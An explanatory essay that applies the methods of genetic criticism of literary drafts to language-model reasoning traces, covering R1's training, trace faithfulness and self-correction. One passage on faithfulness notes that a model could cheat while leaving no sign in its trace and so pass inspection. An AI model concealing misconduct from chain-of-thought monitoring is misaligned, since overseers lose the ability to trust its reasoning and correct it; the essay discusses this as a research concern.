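# Reading model reasoning traces with the methods used on authors' drafts

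## What is genetic criticism, and what is a reasoning trace?

Genetic criticism is the study of how a work was made, based on surviving documents such as notes, drafts, corrected proofs and letters. Its practitioners mostly study literature. They use a novelist's crossings-out to work out what the novelist did, in what order, and sometimes why. A reasoning trace is the long passage of working that some AI language models write before they answer a question. Their makers call these models reasoning models, and many researchers also call the trace a chain of thought. People read traces for much the same reason that scholars read drafts, which is to learn how a result came about.

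### Textual criticism and genetic criticism

Genetic criticism developed alongside textual criticism, an older discipline that studies how copies of a text differ and descend from one another, usually in order to edit it. The classic problem in textual criticism is an ancient or medieval work that survives only in copies, each with its copyist's mistakes. The editor compares the copies and looks for errors they share. If two manuscripts lack the same line, and two scribes would be unlikely to drop that line independently, both probably descend from a lost copy that lacked it too. With enough shared errors, the editor can draw a family tree of the copies, called a stemma, which helps in judging which wording of a disputed passage is the oldest. Conti (2020) lists the stages of the work by their Latin names: *recensio* (drawing the tree and classifying the copies), *emendatio* (choosing and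 correcting readings) and *dispositio* (laying out the edited text with its notes).

A genetic critic may handle the same papers for a different purpose. Where two states of a work differ, a textual critic tends to ask which is accurate and which is corrupt, while a genetic critic takes the difference as meaningful. The *genetic criticism* entry in the Lexicon of Scholarly Editing, an online dictionary of the field, draws this contrast. It associates textual criticism with repetition and genetic criticism with invention, but adds that no invention is pure and that every draft repeats much of the one before. It also compares a finished text to the footprints left after a dance; the genetic critic wants to know about the dance but has only the footprints as evidence.

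The discipline took shape in Paris around 1970. Louis Hay was a young instructor at the Sorbonne writing a doctorate on the German poet Heinrich Heine, whose manuscripts were scattered across Israel, Switzerland and the United States. According to CNRS News' *The Genetic Origins of Literary Works* (2018), Hay lobbied for France to buy them and won the backing of President de Gaulle. The national library acquired the papers, found that none of its curators could read the Gothic script, and asked Hay to sort them. A small group began in 1968 by learning to tell papers, inks and handwritings apart. It became a research centre in 1974, later named the Institut des Textes et Manuscrits Modernes (ITEM). Hay (2017), in *Genetic Criticism*, dates the development of the approach to the 1980s, so the date of around 1970 refers more to the first working group than to a finished method.

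Jean Bellemin-Noël, another of the field's founders, introduced its central term, *avant-texte*, in 1972. Almuth Grésillon, also a founder and a former director of ITEM, asked in 2001 whether the discipline could survive the word processor, which seemed to leave scholars with only clean printouts. Katajamäki and Pulkkinen report in *Genetic Criticism in Motion* (2023) that she thought genetic critics would have to stop using the handwritten deletion as their main model of rewriting and include typescripts, tapes and digital files. They have since done so, and some now use software that logs every keystroke to study how people write.

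French criticism in the 1960s was largely structuralist, meaning that critics analysed a finished text as a system of relations among its parts. Hay describes the genetic approach as a move from structures to processes. According to CNRS News, the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu considered the genetic approach a mere return to old-fashioned philology.

Editors in other countries had long worked on authors' drafts, and their traditions still differ over what an edition is for. In English-language editing, a "critical" edition usually means that the editor establishes one text by choosing among all the wordings the author left, revised and unrevised. German editing has the same roots in classical scholarship, but in its "historical-critical" editions the word *critical* refers more to analysing a text's genesis and history than to choosing a text, as the Lexicon of Scholarly Editing explains in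 its entry *edition (critical)*. German editors also disagree among themselves. *L'édition génétique dans le domaine germanique moderne*, a survey of German genetic editing, describes an older school that takes the last version the writer authorised as its reference, and a younger one that separates what is physically in the manuscript from the editor's interpretation of it.

The Italian material covers the longest period. Italia (2024), in *Italian traditions*, begins with Petrarch, who deliberately kept twenty sheets of drafts containing first versions of 57 poems. Federico Ubaldini published the drafts with their corrections in 1642. In the twentieth century, Italian scholars developed their own discipline, authorial philology, which studies the changes authors make to their texts. Its counterpart in literary criticism dates from 1937, when Gianfranco Contini reviewed an edition of Ariosto's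 drafts and argued for studying corrections as a system, because a change in one place alters the balance of the whole. The philosopher Benedetto Croce replied ten years later that a writer's rough papers were useless for judging the poetry.

The Italian and French approaches produce different books. Italia and Raboni, in *History* (2021), explain that an Italian critical edition prints a chosen base text and places the variants in an apparatus, a body of notes subordinate to it. A French genetic edition presents everything from the first jottings to the late corrections on proofs and ranks none of it below the rest. Many French genetic critics make no edition at all. Gabler (2018), in *The Draft Manuscript as Material Foundation for Genetic Editing and Genetic Criticism*, insists on the distinction between genetic criticism, which is a way of arguing about a work, and genetic editing, which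 is a way of presenting its documents.

### Dossier, avant-texte and variant

Samuel Beckett's short play *A Piece of Monologue* is a useful example for explaining the vocabulary. *Imperfections of the Paper Fossil Record and Creative Concurrence* (2025) traces how it began. In 1977 the actor David Warrilow asked Beckett for a monologue on death. Beckett replied on 1 October with the line "My birth was my death", and the next day he used it to open a first draft. He wrote "all 3rd" in the top corner of that manuscript. The next version, a typescript, has a third-person narrator, and the line becomes "Birth was his death". In the published play it is "Birth was the death of him".

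The *genetic dossier* is all the surviving documents from the making of a work. Here it includes the letter, the manuscript, the typescripts and a scrap of paper with notes for the play on one side and a French poem on the other. Deciding what belongs in a dossier is partly a matter of judgement. Pierre-Marc de Biasi's well-known definition limits it to the documents of a single text that its author regarded as finished or nearly so. The Beckett essay finds this too narrow, and the play's history supports that view. Beckett was also writing a prose work, *Company*, at the time. In May 1978 he tried to insert part of the play into it, changing the line to "the death of you", then crossed the insertion out. A scholar who kept strictly to the play's own papers would miss that version of the line.

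The *avant-texte*, roughly "what comes before the text", is a critic's ordered account of how a work was made, built from the dossier. Some scholars use the term more loosely. Bellemin-Noël applied it to the documents that precede a work, taken together with the work as one system, and Gabler treats dossier and avant-texte as two views of the same material. But the Lexicon of Scholarly Editing's *avant-texte* entry notes that the word always implies a critic's construction, made in relation to a supposed final state of the work. A second *avant-texte* entry in the Lexicon explains that this construction is needed because the raw papers are chaotic, often illegible and without clear limits, so nobody can analyse them until someone has transcribed, selected and arranged them. The strict sense is more useful because it keeps the evidence separate from the interpretation.

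A *variant* is one of two or more wordings that occur at the same place in different versions of a text. "My death", "his death" and "the death of him" are variants. Bellemin-Noël wanted to drop the word, arguing that it implies one true text to which the other wordings are merely alternatives, but scholars have kept using it, and it is hard to do without.

An editor needs to know which of Beckett's wordings to print, while a genetic critic asks what the change did. The essay argues that the third person made the line ambiguous, since "his death" can now be the death of someone other than the person born. It suggests that the death is Christ's, because Beckett was born on a Good Friday. That may be right, but Beckett's papers show only that the pronoun changed and that he had told himself to change it. They don't give his reason, and the essay notes the large jump between the manuscript and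 the typescript.

Scholars disagree about how far past this point a critic may go. Hay finds traces of a sequence of mental operations on a page of Paul Valéry's drafts, where verse gives way to sketches and then to verse again. Italia and Raboni are warier. They follow the editor Dante Isella, who held that a philologist should not try to guess at an author's mental journey, because even the author cannot recall every step of it. They treat a reconstruction as a hypothesis about the order of events on paper, which stands until evidence contradicts it. Their position is easier to defend, because a manuscript is direct evidence of acts of writing, and any claim about the thinking behind those acts needs a further inference.

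### How a reasoning model writes

A language model is a program that has learned, from a very large body of text, to predict what comes next. It works in *tokens*, units of text that are each a word or part of a word. Given all the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the end, and runs the model again on the longer sequence. If *q* is the question and *x*₁, *x*₂, … *x*ₙ are the tokens that follow, the probability of the whole text is a product of single steps:

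p(*x*₁ | *q*) × p(*x*₂ | *q*, *x*₁) × … × p(*x*ₙ | *q*, *x*₁, … *x*ₙ₋₁)

The probability of each token depends on everything before it, so an intermediate result, once written, can influence every later token. This is why writing out the working can help a model reach a better answer. The model also chooses each token partly at random, so it can produce a different text each time someone asks it the same question.

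Earlier models usually went straight to an answer. In 2022 researchers found that models did better on reasoning problems when the prompt told them to think step by step, a technique known as chain-of-thought prompting. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (Marjanović, Patel et al., 2025) describes how reasoning models developed from this technique. It notes that the older step-by-step answers often follow a single approach without exploring others, and that the model cannot abandon that approach if it fails.

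The change came with *reinforcement learning*, in which the model produces attempts, a scoring rule rates them, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. OpenAI showed with o1 in 2024 how much this could improve reasoning, but kept the traces and the training method private. In 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, let users read its traces, and published its training procedure. Far stronger models exist now, but R1 is still a good one to explain because outsiders know how DeepSeek made it.

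DeepSeek began with an experimental version, R1-Zero, by giving an ordinary language model a prompt that asked for the reasoning between one pair of markers and the answer between another. The reward depended on whether the answer was correct and the format right. The training algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), has the model write a group of attempts at each question and compares each attempt's score with the group's average. Suppose the model makes sixteen attempts and four are correct. The update makes the tokens in those four more likely and the tokens in the other twelve less likely, in the reasoning as well as the answer. During training, the average response grew longer, and the model started to go back over what it had written, often with a phrase such as "wait" or "alternatively". Nobody had supplied examples of that behaviour at this stage. The reward did not depend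 on whether the reasoning text accurately described the computation inside the model.

R1-Zero's traces were hard to read and switched between languages, so DeepSeek built R1 itself in further stages:

1. It trained the base model on example traces, some of them R1-Zero's own after filtering and correction by human annotators.
2. It repeated the reinforcement learning, with an extra reward for not mixing languages.
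3. It used the resulting model to generate about 600,000 reasoning examples, added 200,000 examples of other kinds, and trained the original base model afresh on the whole set.
4. It ran a last round of reinforcement learning for helpfulness and harmlessness as well as reasoning.

R1's readable manner is therefore partly the work of people who had views on how a trace ought to read.

R1's traces have a fairly regular structure. Marjanović and colleagues found that the model first restates the problem, then breaks it down and works towards an interim answer, and then re-examines that answer several times before it finishes. Some of the later rounds try a new approach, but many return to reasoning the model has already done, which the researchers call rumination. Qwen3, from the Chinese company Alibaba, writes in a similar way, while OpenAI's gpt-oss has a very different pattern.

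In an invented example, a model has to count the weekdays in a 31-day month that begins on a Saturday. It restates the question, notes that four full weeks contain 20 weekdays, adds the three remaining days and gets 23. Then it writes, "Wait, the extra days are the 29th, 30th and 31st, which are a Saturday, a Sunday and a Monday." Only the Monday is a weekday, so the model corrects the total to 21. It might then check this by counting the Saturdays and Sundays and subtracting those ten days from 31, which also gives 21.

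### Faithfulness, and why people read traces

That "wait" may mark the point where the model detected its mistake. But the model's internal activity might already have favoured 21 several lines earlier, in which case the recount is correct but did not produce the answer. *Faithfulness* is the researchers' term for how far a trace reflects what actually produced the answer.

Faithfulness is separate from correctness. If the model had stopped at 23 because it really did add three days without checking them, the trace would be wrong but faithful. Faithfulness is also separate from plausibility, since a careful reader can find every step of a trace convincing even though it leaves out what determined the answer, such as a hint in the question. Faithfulness also comes in degrees. One trace may contain both a calculation that the answer depended on and a paragraph of checking that made no difference.

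How faithful a trace must be depends on why someone is reading it. A student who wants a worked solution needs only correct steps. A developer investigating why a model fails at some kind of problem needs the trace to show the real cause. Faithfulness matters most to someone monitoring a model for cheating or other misconduct, because a model that cheats without leaving any sign in the trace will pass inspection. Some researchers read traces simply to describe how these models behave. Marjanović and colleagues, who are among them, call the traces "thoughts" but add that the word implies no likeness to human thinking.

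Literary scholars have also begun to read language models closely. *LLMbench* (Berry, 2026) presents a browser tool that sets two models' responses to the same prompt side by side for annotation. It can also show how a response varies from run to run or with small changes to the prompt, and how probable each token was. This is closer to a textual critic's comparison of copies than to the study of how one text came to be. No published work appears to apply genetic criticism to reasoning traces. The comparison between drafts and traces is this report's own, and it depends on whether a trace is a draft at all.

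## How do scholars infer a writer's decisions from a draft?

Genetic critics work backwards from the finished work and the surviving papers to the activity that produced them. Daniel Ferrer, in *Models for genetic criticism* (2024), borrows a term from the sciences and calls this an inverse problem. It is harder than predicting the page from the writer's actions, because different sequences of actions can leave much the same marks. When a page shows a crossed-out word with another above it, the writer may have made the change two seconds after writing the first word or the following winter.

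Scientists usually deal with inverse problems by proposing a model of the process and adjusting it until it fits the data. Ferrer thinks critics do something similar, but their models are usually analogies, such as the idea that a set of manuscripts is like a film of the writer at work, and hardly ever formulae. Critics often rely on an analogy without saying so. Ferrer would rather they stated it, because then they can see its limits. For example, a film has one running order and no missing frames, unlike most sets of manuscripts.

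The Lexicon of Scholarly Editing quotes Pierre-Marc de Biasi, who divides the critic's job into two parts. The first is the technical work of making the drafts readable and open to analysis. The second is to reconstruct the logic by which the work was made, which he thinks a critic can do only from a chosen point of view, such as psychoanalysis or the study of narrative. In practice, a critic assembles the dossier, transcribes it, orders the documents and then the changes, classifies each change, and only then proposes a reason for it. Each step depends on the earlier ones, so a critic who explains a change before dating it may be explaining something that never happened.

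### Assembling and transcribing the papers

Sullivan argues in *Revision* (2024) that a dossier is nearly always missing something important. Most of Henry James's novels survive in three printed forms: the magazine version, the first book, and the collected New York Edition, for which he revised them heavily. His agent pasted the old text onto large sheets with wide margins to give James room to rewrite, but most of those sheets are lost, so critics can list his changes but can't see how he arrived at them. The published facsimiles of James Joyce's papers fill 63 volumes, more than anyone can easily master, yet even they cover the last stages of his books better than the earliest.

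Digital files also leave gaps in the record of a writer's revisions. Bekius and Van Hulle report in *The twenty-first century* (2024) that the Flemish author Bart Moeyaert gave them a USB stick with his drafts for three linked books. One book's folder held fifty documents, while another held two, one with a version of the text and one with a couple of revisions. The number of files depends on how Moeyaert saved his work, so it doesn't show that he hardly revised the second book. Having more files doesn't always help, either. Sullivan points out that saving a new version on a computer takes almost no effort, so a long run of daily copies may hide the important changes among trivial ones.

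A critic also has to show that the author made the changes. The two early texts of *King Lear*, the Quarto and the Folio, differ in many places, and in the early 1980s several scholars argued that all the significant differences were Shakespeare's own careful revisions. Sullivan cites Sidney Thomas's 1984 reply that this argument risked proving only its own premises, because its supporters had assumed revision and then found a purpose in every variant, down to brief phrases. A critic who assumes that every variant has a purpose will mistake a copyist's errors for revisions.

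A transcriber has to decide which words replaced which. Italia, in *Methods* (2021), gives an example from Giacomo Leopardi's poem *La vita solitaria*. Leopardi first wrote that his heart, thinking that no living soul cares for it, returns ("riede") to its iron sleep. He then cut the clause about no living soul and replaced "riede" with "ritorna", another verb for returning, so that the heart returns quickly to its iron sleep. Some editions print corrections in columns, line by line. In that layout every word is accurate, but "thinking" seems to become "returns", and "returns" seems to become "quickly", two changes that Leopardi never made. Italia therefore wants readers to be able to check an editor's record of variants against images of the manuscript.

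### Putting the changes in order

Letters, dated files, and types of paper can help put the documents in order, but the sequence of pages in a notebook is a less reliable guide than it seems. Wim Van Mierlo, who wrote the chapter on handwriting and paper in the collection by Katajamäki and Pulkkinen, describes the notebook in which Tennyson drafted "The Voyage of Maeldune", a poem about a chieftain who sails from island to island. Tennyson turned the notebook upside down, used it from back to front, and gave each island its own page in no particular order. His first version of the Isle of Towers comes after his later versions, so someone who read the pages in sequence would get the history of that stanza backwards.

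Within a page, scholars mainly ask whether the writer made an *immediate revision*, while still writing the sentence, or a *later revision*, on rereading. According to the Lexicon's entry *revision*, changes made on rereading sit between the lines or in the margins. In an immediate revision, the writer more often crosses out the last few words and continues on the same line. But a writer can also add a word above a line moments after finishing it, so Italia looks for further evidence.

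Ink is the simplest kind of evidence. In the ninth line of the manuscript of *L'infinito*, Leopardi changed "fra" to "tra" (both mean "among"). The correction is in redder ink and a thinner stroke than the text around it, so he probably made it at another time. The sense of the sentence can be just as useful. In the seventh line he wrote "Io mi", crossed out "mi", and continued with "nel pensier mi fingo" ("I imagine in my thoughts"). He must have crossed out the first "mi" before continuing, because otherwise the line would have had the same pronoun twice and a syllable too many.

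Grammar can indicate that a writer made a correction immediately, even when its position above the line makes it look like a later revision. In Alessandro Manzoni's draft of the novel that became *The Betrothed*, "un" is written above the article "una", and the next word, "galantuomo", is a masculine noun that needs "un". Italia concludes that Manzoni changed the article while he was writing the sentence, presumably because he had been about to use a feminine noun. This is very probably right, though he could have written an ungrammatical phrase by mistake and corrected it on rereading, which would leave the same marks. Elsewhere in the draft, Manzoni inserted "che" above the line in a sentence that makes sense with or without it, so the grammar gives no reason to think he made that change immediately.

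Scholars can sometimes infer the order of a writer's changes from the layout of the page. Leopardi gave his poem to the moon three successive titles on one manuscript: "La Luna" (The Moon), "La Luna o la Ricordanza" (The Moon, or Remembrance), and "La Ricordanza". The first two are in identical ink, but the words "o la Ricordanza" run off to the right, and an author who had planned the long title would have centred it. Italia infers that "La Luna" was already there when Leopardi added them. The final change, to "La Ricordanza", resembles corrections further down the page that Leopardi made at a later stage, so she groups them as one round of revision.

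Van Mierlo infers the order of Keats's revisions from the manuscript of "Ode to a Nightingale". The first line originally ended "a painful numbness falls". Keats changed "painful" to "drowsy" and "falls" to "pains". He must have done this before starting the second line, Van Mierlo reasons, because the last word of that line, "drunk", dips to avoid "pains", which was already there. The third line ends with "drains", to rhyme with "pains". So Keats either invented the third line on the spot, after changing the first, or was reworking lines he had drafted elsewhere. Van Mierlo thinks he was reworking them, although scholars generally believe that this was the only manuscript. Keats's friend Charles Brown did remember seeing four or five scraps of paper.

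Van Mierlo also uses handwriting as evidence. People write less regularly when they compose than when they copy, and three of the later stanzas are in a careful, rounded hand. But Van Mierlo shows that Keats's writing stayed calm and regular while he struggled with a passage of *Lamia*, so neatness is weak evidence that he was copying. The dip in "drunk" shows the order of two acts of writing about as firmly as a manuscript can, while the existence of an earlier draft is a reasonable guess.

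### Kinds of change

Sullivan sorts changes to a sentence into *substitutions*, *additions* and *deletions*. Another kind, *transposition*, moves words or passages without replacing them. Tennyson seems to have planned for transposition. He kept each stanza of his voyage poem on a separate page, which let him rearrange the islands without recopying the poem, and at some point he numbered them.

Scholars label a change as an addition or a deletion based on the order they have already established for the versions. A clause found in only one of two versions was added if the version without it came first, and deleted if that version came second. A critic who has the order wrong will report that a writer was expanding a passage when the writer was cutting it.

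Real changes don't always fit a single label, as the drafts of the Flemish novelist Gie Bogaert's *Roosevelt* show. The book's main narrator is a square in Antwerp, and Bogaert spent time there filling a notebook with whatever he saw. He then typed the novel with logging software that saved a copy at every session, so one passage survives in 23 versions. In the notebook he noted a tram with advertisements for Turkey. In the typed drafts he made two plain substitutions, changing Turkey to Istanbul and later the tram to a tourist bus. Then he turned "A tourist bus advertises for Istanbul" into "On a tourist bus, Istanbul is being advertised", which in Dutch both moves the main verb to the end and changes its form. In the next session he made an addition, specifying that the advertisement was for a summer holiday. Sorting the changes this way shows that most of them make the detail more specific,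 but it doesn't explain why Bogaert wanted that.

### Kafka's change from "I" to "K."

Franz Kafka began *The Castle* in the first person. He later decided to write about a man called K. instead, and went back through the manuscript replacing each *ich* ("I") with "K." Dorrit Cohn studied the change in *K. enters "The Castle"* (1968), and Bekius and Van Hulle use her article to show what scholars can and cannot determine from an ordinary manuscript.

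Cohn found the first "K." that Kafka wrote directly into the text, with no deleted *ich* beneath it. It comes near the beginning of the third chapter, during K.'s first conversation with Frieda in the bar of the Herrenhof. By then, at the latest, Kafka had thought of using the third person. It is less clear when he corrected the earlier pages. He may have gone back to them at once, written on for a while first, or even begun correcting them before he reached this line.

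Cohn also listed ten other revisions that might belong with the change of person. To show that a revision resulted from the switch, she first had to show that Kafka made it during or after the switch. She could say this with certainty for three of the ten, but the other seven could be older. A new sentence with "K." in its original line must be later than the decision to use "K.", but Kafka could have crossed out an adjective on an early page before or after that decision.

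She was also careful about the motive. Because the first direct "K." appears in the scene with Frieda, she suggested that the difficulty of writing that scene may have prompted the change. She added that Kafka's reasons might have built up slowly rather than in a "sudden insight". The position of the first "K." fits either account, because it shows only when Kafka acted on the idea, and he could have been considering it for weeks.

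Bekius and Van Hulle imagine that Kafka had typed the novel on a computer with *keystroke logging* software, which records each key press and its time. They could then see whether he paused before the first "K.", whether he corrected the earlier pages before continuing, and where all ten of Cohn's revisions fell. That would remove the uncertainty about the seven. They still could not be sure of his motive, since a pause before "K." could mean that he was hesitating over the change or that somebody had interrupted him.

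### What a keystroke log adds

Some living writers have agreed to let researchers log their work. The Flemish author David Troch was logged while he wrote his short story "Mondini" between 8 August and 4 October 2020. The logging program, Inputlog, runs in the background of Microsoft Word, records keystrokes and mouse movements, and saves a copy of the document at the start and end of each session. Bekius and Van Hulle suggest that the resulting data may be "records" rather than "traces". The logger exists to document the writing, whereas a crossed-out word on paper is a by-product of it.

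"Mondini" is about a man who has fled drought and heat, lost his partner and daughter on the way, and now lives alone in an Italian mountain village. In the second paragraph he thinks about how people used to wink at each other, flirt, buy each other drinks, share a cigarette and end up in bed. In the tenth paragraph he remembers his partner, Evelina, coming home with cigarettes and offering him one exactly as she had after she first winked at him. The reader then realises that the second paragraph also described how the couple met.

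Troch wrote the words that make this link explicit in session 24, on 27 August. From the saved copies alone, a critic would probably conclude that he thought of it then. The log of session 15, eight days earlier, gives a different picture:

1. Troch began by revising the second paragraph. In the old version people greeted each other, chatted and perhaps had a drink. In the new one they flirted, offered each other a glass and ended up in bed. There was still no cigarette.
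2. He went on to revise other passages and add sentences.
3. He chose the name Evelina and put it into a sentence in the tenth paragraph, where the narrator imagines that she has just gone out to buy cigarettes.
4. He immediately moved the cursor back to the second paragraph and added "shared a cigarette" and "winked at each other".

Comparing the copies saved before and after this session would reveal all the same new words, but not that Troch added the shared cigarette straight after working on the sentence about Evelina's cigarettes. Bekius and Van Hulle take that timing, together with the cursor's jump from one paragraph to the other, as evidence that rereading the later sentence led him to change the earlier one. They conclude that he had connected the two paragraphs long before he made the connection explicit.

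It is harder to say how much Troch had connected. Bekius and Van Hulle admit that he may have meant the second paragraph to become a private memory, or may only have been reminded that smoking, too, belonged to the vanished world, or that it could have been something else entirely. The log is good evidence that one cigarette suggested the other, but weaker evidence that Troch already saw the second paragraph as the story of how the couple met. The wink is a small difficulty for both claims, because Bekius and Van Hulle describe the sentence about Evelina as mentioning cigarettes but no wink, so the wink came from somewhere else.

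Bekius and Van Hulle explain the gap with a model of writing that the researcher John R. Hayes published in 2012. The model divides the work among a "proposer" that suggests an idea, an "evaluator" that accepts or rejects it, a "translator" that puts it into words, and a "transcriber" that writes them down. A keystroke logger captures only the transcriber's output. Scholars have to infer everything before that, and Troch may have considered and dropped any number of ideas without touching a key. Bekius and Van Hulle therefore call their approach to a writer's thinking asymptotic, after a curve that gets ever closer to a line but never meets it. A log shows the order of a writer's actions and can narrow down when the writer must already have had an idea, but it doesn't show when the idea first occurred.

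### Proposing a reason

The *revision* entry in the Lexicon quotes John Bryant, who calls a cancellation or insertion "the visible sign of altered intentions". This is true of many revisions, but not when a writer types "speling" and corrects it a second later, as in the kind of log Bekius and Van Hulle mention. Even when the writer's intention has changed, the revision alone doesn't show why, as with Beckett's pronoun in *A Piece of Monologue*.

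Scholars can learn more by looking for a reason that explains many changes at once. In *The Portrait of a Lady*, James originally gave Ralph Touchett "a certain fund of indolence", which he changed to "a secret hoard of indifference" for the New York Edition. Sullivan suggests that the sound of "certain" may have led James to "secret". That example alone would be only an ingenious guess, but she finds similar pairs elsewhere, where "lived" became "dived" and "manful" became "painful". James had by then started dictating his work to a secretary, which would have given him a reason to attend to sound. Sullivan notes that nobody has yet studied this side of his revising. Testing the idea would require counting how often his substitutions echo the old word and comparing that with the rate expected by chance, because a reader who looks for rhymes among thousands of changes will find some.

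Critics can easily argue in a circle when they infer an author's aims from revisions. The American editor Thomas Tanselle proposed in 1976 that some revisions are meant to turn a work into a different sort of work, while others only refine the work as the author already conceives it. Sullivan finds this distinction attractive in theory but hard to use. An editor rarely has independent knowledge of the author's aim, so the editor infers it from the changes and then sorts the changes by that aim.

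When writers leave notes to themselves, scholars can use them to learn the reasons for a decision. Ian McEwan began sketching *Atonement* from the viewpoint of Robbie, a young man falsely accused of a crime, and decided that this was a "dead end". In the same notebook he asked himself what was good about the story and answered, "Only Briony really". Briony is the girl who accuses Robbie, and McEwan wanted her because she is a watcher and a writer. Because he wrote this reason down when he made the choice, it deserves more trust than authors' later accounts of their methods, which may not match their drafts, as Van Hulle warns in *Metaphors for the writing process*.

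Scholars need to date even notes of this kind. In session 285 of *Roosevelt*, Bogaert changed "A boy splashes water at girls" to "Look at that boy splashing water at girls", so that the square addresses the reader. In the next session he typed a list of commands about looking, smelling and listening, and used it to add lines such as "Do you smell the sweat?" He had made the first change before he wrote the list, although the list looks like a plan for all the changes. He may have had the plan in mind all along, or he may have made one change by instinct, liked the effect, and then turned it into a policy.

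Some of a writer's decisions leave no marks on the draft. Sullivan quotes the novelist Monica Ali, who revises every day and often changes little. Each time Ali rereads a sentence and keeps it, she makes a decision that doesn't alter the page. Other writers revise in their heads. Wordsworth said that he composed "We Are Seven" while walking in a grove, starting from the last line and making the last stanza first. By the time he came indoors, he needed only an opening stanza. A manuscript written from top to bottom after that walk would not show that he had started at the end.

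### Reading drafts backwards from the result

The most persistent danger is *teleological reading*, which treats each draft as a step towards the final text, as if the writer had been aiming at it throughout. Critics already know the final text and find it hard to set that knowledge aside, so they can mistake what a change eventually led to for the writer's reason for making it.

Sullivan says that perhaps all critics are too easily tempted by stories in which a text improves until it becomes fully itself. Writers sometimes choose one reading, reject it, and then choose it again. Different parts of a work may also conflict, and writers sometimes make their work worse. Italia calls the idea that a text gets better with each edition a "false myth". She cites the philologist Alfredo Stussi's view that a first edition usually comes out of a writer's most intense period of creation, so later versions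 may lose something.

The files for Moeyaert's *Het paradijs*, his retelling of the story of Eden, are a good test of the objection because they are dated so close together. He began with a male narrator and then switched to God. On 3 March 2010 God mentions a forbidden tree, and there is a hint of a snake. Over the next two days the tree and the snake become explicit and the snake's paragraph grows. By 8 March there is talk of apples, and on 9 March the man finds the woman with the snake in her lap. A critic who had only these drafts would see a steady movement towards the biblical story. On 10 March Moeyaert returned to a male narrator and cut the tree and the snake, keeping only an apple pie from that whole development.

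Bogaert spent session after session making his advertisement more exact, changing Turkey to a summer holiday in Istanbul, but that sentence is also missing from the published novel. A teleological reader, who interprets drafts by the finished book, would see no purpose in this work, though it evidently had one at the time. Unfinished works with several rival endings are even harder for such a reader because they have no final text.

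Van Mierlo finds the same problem in how some writers keep their papers. The poet George Crabbe filled notebooks with verse in every state, from pencilled beginnings to fair copies, in no apparent order. He left much of it unpublished and seems to have been storing material for later use. Asking which finished poem each page was leading to assumes a goal that may not have been there.

A reasonable reply is that writers do have aims. Sullivan distinguishes a revision, the difference between two versions, from revising, an activity with goals. A writer may decide to condense an opening before knowing which sentences to cut. A critic who refused to mention such goals would describe the changes less accurately. Critics also need the finished work because they could hardly decide without it which papers belong in the avant-texte.

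Both points seem right, but the most important part of the objection still holds. Scholars can legitimately use the outcome to choose which documents to study, but it is poor evidence of what a writer wanted months earlier. If a critic says that an author was aiming at something in March, the evidence should come from March, as it does with McEwan's notebook.

This objection also applies to Bekius and Van Hulle's reading of "Mondini". They studied session 15 knowing what Troch would write in session 24, and that knowledge makes the shared cigarette look like the beginning of the couple's story. If Troch had abandoned "Mondini" on 19 August, the log would still show his cursor moving from Evelina's cigarettes to the second paragraph. A critic reading that log would have good reason to say that one sentence had prompted the other, but would probably take the cigarette for a period detail.

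## Is a reasoning trace a draft?

Genetic critics spend much of their effort working out the order in which a writer wrote a draft, using evidence such as ink and grammar to tell immediate revisions from later ones. A reasoning trace doesn't require this work, because the model adds its tokens one after another and the order on the page is the order of writing. In this respect a trace is more like the keystroke log of David Troch's "Mondini" than like a page of Leopardi. But Troch's log is informative largely because it shows him going back to change an earlier paragraph. A standard reasoning model can write that an earlier step was wrong, but it can't go back and change that step.

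### A text that only grows

Writers delete, insert and reorder. A standard reasoning model only adds tokens at the end, and the probability of each one depends on the question *q* and all the tokens so far:

p(*x*ₖ₊₁ | *q*, *x*₁, … *x*ₖ)

The text to the right of the bar never loses a token. In an invented example, a model has to multiply 17 by 24 and writes:

1. 17 × 20 = 340.
2. 17 × 4 = 58.
3. 340 + 58 = 398.
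4. Wait, 17 × 4 is 68.
5. 340 + 68 = 408.

A person working in pencil would rub out 58 and 398, leaving three correct lines on the page. In the trace, both wrong figures remain, and the probability of every later token, including those in the answer, depends on them as well as on the correction. This usually does no harm because the correction is there too, but if the question then asks for half the product, the model could halve the wrong one.

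A crossed-out word on paper also stays legible, but the writer has marked the word itself as rejected. In the trace, line 2 is unchanged, and line 4 makes the 398 wrong without mentioning it. A trace therefore contains only additions, some of which announce a deletion, substitution or transposition. The reader and the model both have to work out how much of the earlier text each announcement affects.

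Models don't always manage this. In *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025) studied ten reasoning models on mathematics and science questions, with sixteen traces for each question. They had another model turn each trace into a graph of its steps and mark the steps in abandoned attempts. For all ten models, among traces for the same question, those with a larger share of abandoned steps were less likely to end in the right answer. Because a struggling model might both abandon more attempts and fail more often, they also took traces that had gone wrong and cut out the failed attempt, and accuracy rose substantially. They conclude that a failed attempt biases the reasoning that follows it, and that models do not fully "unsee" a mistake when they turn back from it.

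*ARBOR* (2026) describes a system for locating failures in long traces. One of its categories, "derive-after-prune", covers an extreme case in which the model reasons from a hypothesis it has already rejected.

### Systems that revise in place

Some AI systems do rewrite earlier text. A coding agent, which is a model that can run commands and edit files, may write a function, run the tests and replace three lines that failed. If the software saves each state of the file, the old and new lines are variants in the ordinary sense, because they occupy the same place in two versions. A critic could compare these versions much as Bekius and Van Hulle compared the 23 saved versions of Gie Bogaert's passage. The agent's trace normally keeps growing while the file changes, so an investigator may have both the versions and a running text written alongside them, a combination few novelists leave.

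Diffusion language models can revise the text they are generating. They begin with a row of blanks, called masks, and fill several at each step, in any order. Yao (2026), in *Remask, Don't Replace*, explains that filling several blanks at once can produce mismatched words, because the model predicts each one without seeing what it is putting in the others. It might (to invent an example) write "Los" in one blank and "York" in the next. The mismatch then becomes part of the context for later predictions.

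Filling blanks in any order is still not revision, because in the standard method a token stays fixed once the model has written it (*When Should Diffusion Language Models Reconsider Their Commitments?*, 2026). Early mistakes become permanent, which *Revise, Don't Freeze* (2026) describes as especially harmful in mathematics and code, where one wrong digit can constrain everything after it. Researchers have added ways to change tokens. Yao's method finds tokens whose probability under the model is now low, turns them back into blanks and lets the model fill them again later. *Revise, Don't Freeze* lets a token change directly into another. *Targeted Remasking* (2026) starts from LLaDA2.1, a diffusion model that already has an editing step, and blanks suspected errors instead of overwriting them. Yao compared blanking with immediate replacement, using the same test for suspicious tokens, and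 blanking gave better results.

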